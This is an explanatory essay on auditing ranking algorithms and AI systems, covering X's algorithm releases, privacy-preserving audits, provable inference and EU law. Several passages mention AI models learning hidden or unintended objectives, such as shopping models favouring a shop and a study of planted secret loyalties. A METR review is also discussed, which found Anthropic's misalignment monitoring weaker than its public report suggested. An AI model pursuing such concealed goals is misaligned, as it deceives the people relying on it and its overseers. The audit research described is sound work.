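X has released more of its ranking system than any other large social network, in several stages. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the first release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) covers the January 2026 release, and X (2026) describes an update in May. The fullest accounts of the August release are Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) and Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

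| Release | What X added | What auditors still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code and, in a separate file, the weights for likes, replies and other actions | Trained models, user data, and training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts |
| January 2026 | Code for a new ranker built on a Grok-like model | The action weights, training data and trained model |
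| May 2026 | A pipeline that runs the ranker from start to finish | The action weights |
| August 2026 | The action weights, filters, and the training code X uses itself | Real users' data, and the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules |

In Narayanan's view, the action weights were the most useful part of the 2023 release. Engineers adjust them often, so they store them separately from the main code. X withheld the weights from its January 2026 release "for security reasons", which made that release less informative than the 2023 one.

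The August release restored the weights. Antipov lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for reporting a post. X later explained that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not actual counts, after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X also said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. For a typical post, the chance of a report therefore subtracts less than half of what the chance of a like adds.

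None of the weights Antipov lists is for accuracy. Apart from the filters, a false post and a true one get the same score if X predicts the same reactions to both. An auditor can use the weights to establish that the specified objective is mostly predicted user behaviour, which no sock-puppet experiment has shown as conclusively. Whether this objective is misaligned depends on whether X presents the feed as a guide to quality or to what people will respond to.

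The code also contains rules that could produce a skew without mentioning politics. X multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author. If the *Courier* and a national newspaper both have posts that score 0.40, the *Courier*'s post will drop to 0.30 for a reader who follows only the newspaper. Outlets with few followers will lose most from this, although another rule boosts some posts by small accounts.

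Code is especially informative about hand-written rules. Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications* describes a filter called Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which X added to the published code on 14 August. If an account has been notified to Brazil's electoral court, the filter removes its posts from the For You feeds of people who don't follow it. An outside experiment might have detected the drop in reach, but it would have been hard to tell whether this rule or a fall in demand had caused it.

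The omissions matter more for rules the system learned. X supplied synthetic data and smaller versions of the model for experiments. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the release. This shows that the code works, but a model trained on invented users can't show what X's own model learned from real ones about, say, conservative news. The Grok systems X withheld could also affect the *Courier*'s reach if they wrongly flagged its posts.

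It is also unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A reviewer could compare the scores recorded by the live feed with those the published code gives for the same users and posts, using the same trained model.

Published code also goes out of date. Social Media Today says X never updated the 2023 release, although Musk promised it would. Musk has also announced a new ranking model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and a retrieval model that searches for posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that X has not disclosed how much influence these have compared with likes and other signals. An auditor working from the old code might therefore describe a ranking system that X no longer uses.

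### Is source code worth reading?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that, with the right rules about record-keeping, discrimination by an algorithm can be easier to prove than discrimination by a person. A manager who rejects a candidate may lie about the reason or not know it. But the people who build a hiring algorithm must choose the outcome it predicts, the information it may use and the examples it learns from. If the law makes them keep records of these choices, a court can examine each one.

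They separate the "trainer", the algorithm that learns from data, from the "screener" it produces, which scores the candidates. For a news rater, the trainer's records would show whether the developer trained it to predict fact-checkers' verdicts or readers' clicks. The auditor could also run altered articles through the screener, as in any counterfactual test. In this argument, records and queries complement each other, but only if the developer kept the records and someone has the power to demand them.

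*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. It isn't sufficient because even experts can fail to predict what a program will do by reading it, a learning system's code reveals little without the data, and a reader can't tell whether the company used that code for a particular decision. It isn't necessary because a company can prove cryptographically that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. Such a proof would show that X had applied one rule to everyone, but the rule could still be a bad measure of quality.

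Google argued to the EU in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs is better than reading source code. For a large neural network this is often right, because the code that runs a language model would be much the same whether the model had learned to value accuracy or to penalise conservative outlets.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues also think that someone has to run an algorithm to find out what it will do, because reading the code won't show this. The records they value most are the training data and the chosen objective. Narayanan similarly argues that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The argument against reading source code therefore doesn't apply to disclosing data, reward weights or prompts. In the GPT-4o, Grok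 and Facebook cases, the decisive record was a reward signal, an instruction or a weight, and nobody needed to read the rest of the program.

### When the model learns something else

The main limit of a process audit is that the records describe the objective the developers specified, which may differ from the one the model learned. The reward models that preferred "Love" and "Freedom" were trained with identical data and settings. Song and colleagues rewarded their shopping models only for choosing the more suitable product, yet the models learned to favour a shop. An auditor who read either specification would have found nothing wrong.

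X has moved more of its ranking out of written rules and into trained models. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann says that preferences for Musk's posts, and for Republican posts over Democratic ones, were directly visible in earlier code. He argues that in the new system such preferences are inside the model, which has learned that anger attracts attention, so nobody at X needs to write them down. The January release included no trained model to test this claim on. His claim is consistent with experiments that found X's algorithm amplifying conservative posts, but those experiments couldn't identify the cause either.

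Training data can show where a learned objective is likely to go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a rater on 1,000 correctly labelled outlets:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 450 | 50 |
| Right-leaning | 50 | 450 |

All the labels are correct, and reliability is the only criterion in the specification. But a model that ignored reliability and passed every left-leaning outlet would still be right 90 per cent of the time. That shortcut gives the wrong answer for only 100 outlets in the data, and the model may not have learned enough from them to avoid it.

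An auditor who has seen this table knows which outlets to test. A rater that had learned to judge outlets by political leaning would get 90 per cent of its verdicts right on a new sample with the same proportions, but it would get every verdict wrong on a sample of only reliable right-leaning outlets, such as the *Courier*, and unreliable left-leaning ones.

Some problems in the data are harder to see. Screening worked in Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty study because the planted examples looked suspicious when read. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, training on dry answers about economics shifted GPT-4.1's politics, and those answers would probably have passed the same screening. To catch such a shift, the auditor has to question the model about subjects that the training data don't cover, both before and after training.

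## How could auditors be given deeper access, and what do they have now?

To check whether training had shifted a commercial news rater's politics, an auditor would need the model from before and after training, and only the company has both versions. The model's activations, reward weights and live logs are also on company servers. Giving auditors copies would risk leaks, so researchers have proposed ways to let auditors use this material without removing it from those servers.

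| Form of access | What the auditor can run | What the company risks | Who controls the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Permitted tools on the real model's internals | The auditor could reconstruct part of the model | The company chooses the tools |
| Secure room at the company | Almost any test | Visitors could leak what they learn | The auditor, under the company's security rules |
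| Remote computation | Approved code on company data | Answers could reveal facts about users | The company approves each question |
| Platform-run experiment | A trial of a changed ranker on real users | Lost engagement, or harm to users | An outsider designs it and the company runs it |
| Cryptographic proof | A check on which model or rule gave an answer | High computing costs | The company makes the proof and outsiders check it |

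### Using a model without copying it

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets auditors run any white-box method but doesn't let them copy the weights. In one version, the company gives auditors a mock model and mock data to examine freely. The auditors use these to write their tests, which the company then runs on the real model. An auditor could prepare a gradient analysis of the *Courier*'s homepage this way and get back only a list of the words that raised or lowered the page's score.

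It is hard to decide which answers are safe to release. Suppose one unit of a neural network multiplies three activations by three secret weights and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

An auditor who sees the activations and the total gets one equation per query, so three queries with sufficiently different activations are enough to solve for all three weights. Casper and colleagues warn that releasing products of weights and activations could therefore be riskier than releasing a small subset of the weights. They suggest that companies should be able to object to particular requests and that someone should adjudicate.

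Auditors who work in a secure room at the company can use the model more freely. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws can impose penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because rival developers regularly try to recruit them.

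### A trial at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The best-documented trial of remote computation on real recommenders came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* reports that the trial began as a project of the American and New Zealand governments, Twitter and Microsoft, with software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

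Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how external researchers studied the recommendation algorithm of Dailymotion, a French video platform, in 2023. Dailymotion put data about its videos, and how strongly its algorithm recommended them, on a secure server. It gave the researchers mock data so they could write their code. The researchers proposed to test whether the algorithm amplified sexually suggestive videos and explained exactly how they would do so. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run. The researchers received the results but never saw the real data. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

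*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) reports that the LinkedIn data covered 70 million feed-ranking events in 18 industry categories. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10 per cent of videos received 75 per cent of recommendations.

The trial protected users with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that the result hardly depends on any one person. If one person can change a count by at most 1, a common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 0.1, counts are off by 10 on average, which makes no difference to a count of a million views but could obscure the *Courier*'s 20 views in a small town. Each answer also uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, so if the total budget is 1, the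 auditor can ask only ten such questions.

Beers and Toner think the Dailymotion method could show whether a recommender has a partisan lean. Finding one would be evidence of a skew, but not of an attribute effect. The LinkedIn study also compared each industry's share of posts with its share of American employment. A gap could come from the pool of posts rather than the ranking.

Researchers who can't see individual records have to trust that the company has supplied the right ones. Beers and Toner say future versions could check that a company hasn't deleted logs or swapped the model. In the versions used so far, the company could refuse any question.

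A later test let the developer and the evaluator keep their material private from each other. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI) supplied questions about biology. Both were loaded into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that issues certificates showing which code it ran. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took less than two hours. Beers and Toner say the largest models would need significant engineering work. For a news rater, an enclave would let auditors keep their test articles private, so the company couldn't train the rater to pass.

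### Experiments that the platform runs

*Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* argues that the best methods for studying how recommenders affect users are the ones companies use internally. It proposes using these methods to answer questions of public interest, starting with the spread of terrorist and violent extremist content. Haupt's plan to randomise a small part of a platform's traffic is similar.

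Suppose outsiders suspect that one signal in a news feed makes posts from the *Courier* appear less often. They ask the platform to switch the signal off for one random group of users and keep it on for another. Each group sees 10 million posts. The *Courier* supplies 10,000 of them with the signal on and 10,600 with it off. If each display were independent, the difference between the groups would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √20,600, or 144, so a difference of 600 would be strong evidence that the signal has this effect. In practice, one reader sees many related posts, which makes the uncertainty larger.

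Such an experiment identifies a cause inside the ranker, which sock puppets can't do, and the platform can keep everything else fixed. The auditors would still need to determine whether the signal measures reliability, demand or something illegitimate. They should also assign users to groups themselves and receive the logs, so that they don't have to trust that the platform ran the test they designed.

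*A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) reviews audits of content moderation and self-preferencing. It concludes that auditors can do meaningful work with very restricted access, but that a platform's support can make precise, general and causal findings much easier to get.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can replace some of that trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype released on 2 November. The company publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to each answer that the committed model produced it, and anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the answer can check that proof. An auditor could use this to confirm that the public gets the same rater the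 auditor tested.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models that Loru and colleagues tested as a news rater. Preparing the model takes about 39 minutes. One graphics processor then handles about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, using 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

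At those speeds, proving 10,000 ratings of that length would take one processor about 26 hours, and checking them one after another would take 47 hours. That is too slow for every rating a large service produces, but reasonable for a random sample. The company could store its inputs and answers, then prove the ones the auditor picks.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the prototype is also limited to 1,024 tokens, which many news articles exceed. It requires whole-number arithmetic and answers chosen without randomness, but commercial services usually run models differently. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the provable version's preferred words at every position. A failed match would therefore not show that a company had swapped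 models.

FlashProve proves which model answered, but it can't show that the model values accuracy. For a simple ranker, a company could prove that it had applied a stated rule. Suppose it commits to the rule

score = 0.7 × reliability + 0.3 × demand.

If the *Courier* has a reliability of 0.9 and a demand of 0.2, it should score 0.69. If the company records its reliability as 0.5, the score falls to 0.41 and the proof is still valid, because the arithmetic is correct. The auditor would have to check separately where the 0.5 came from.

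### Do companies have good reasons to refuse?

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets, weaken security and violate users' privacy. Beers and Toner reply that these are no longer conclusive reasons to refuse. Their argument is more convincing for logs than for the internals of the largest models, because researchers have already analysed logs without seeing the logs themselves.

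Another objection is that publishers would game the ranker. For instance, X's published weights favour copied links over likes, so a publisher might urge readers to copy links. That is a reason to be careful about publishing weights, but a company can show them to an auditor in confidence. The drawback is that the public then has to rely on the auditor's interpretation of them.

### What EU law provides

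Without a company's help, outsiders mostly collect what a platform displays, using automated downloads, sock puppet accounts or volunteers. Harpenau and colleagues note that platforms' terms may forbid this and that its legality is uncertain, although some court rulings have favoured auditors.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers stronger rights to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

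These platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, so passing it doesn't mean that a feed ranks news by quality. The European Commission has wider powers. It can inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of its algorithms and order access to them.

Several early cases were about researchers' access to data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers in a similar way. The following month it extended a separate investigation of X to cover the feed's switch to a ranker based on Grok. That investigation is closer to the *Courier*'s complaint, but it concerns how X manages risks, and the Commission could find a breach without establishing what criteria the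 ranker uses.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code. Under the Act's timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission can use them when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. A low rating for one newspaper would probably not meet either condition.

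*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit could have found. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

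### Auditors who need the company's permission

Reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show that unpublished material is valuable but that depending on a company for it is a problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

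They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples changed their view of one safeguard but not their overall conclusion. Readers of only the public version would have had no reason to correct their view of that safeguard.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But when a company can veto reviews, the published ones are hard to interpret as a group, because any it blocked would be missing.

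METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, and also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

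A related METR study examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and that METR also interviewed employees, but that redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

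In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to that of employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence for this role, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. SE Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify auditors with such ties.

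In METR's defence, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Its reviews in October and November also criticised Anthropic, which is good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. The reviews can't show what would happen if a company withdrew that access after a damaging report.

An auditor of a news rater would be in the same position if the company could cancel the audit once the masthead tests began to look bad. Beers and Toner therefore want legal backing for research that companies would rather decline, and protection for auditors against lawsuits and account suspensions. They cite the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed US bill under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to provide the data.
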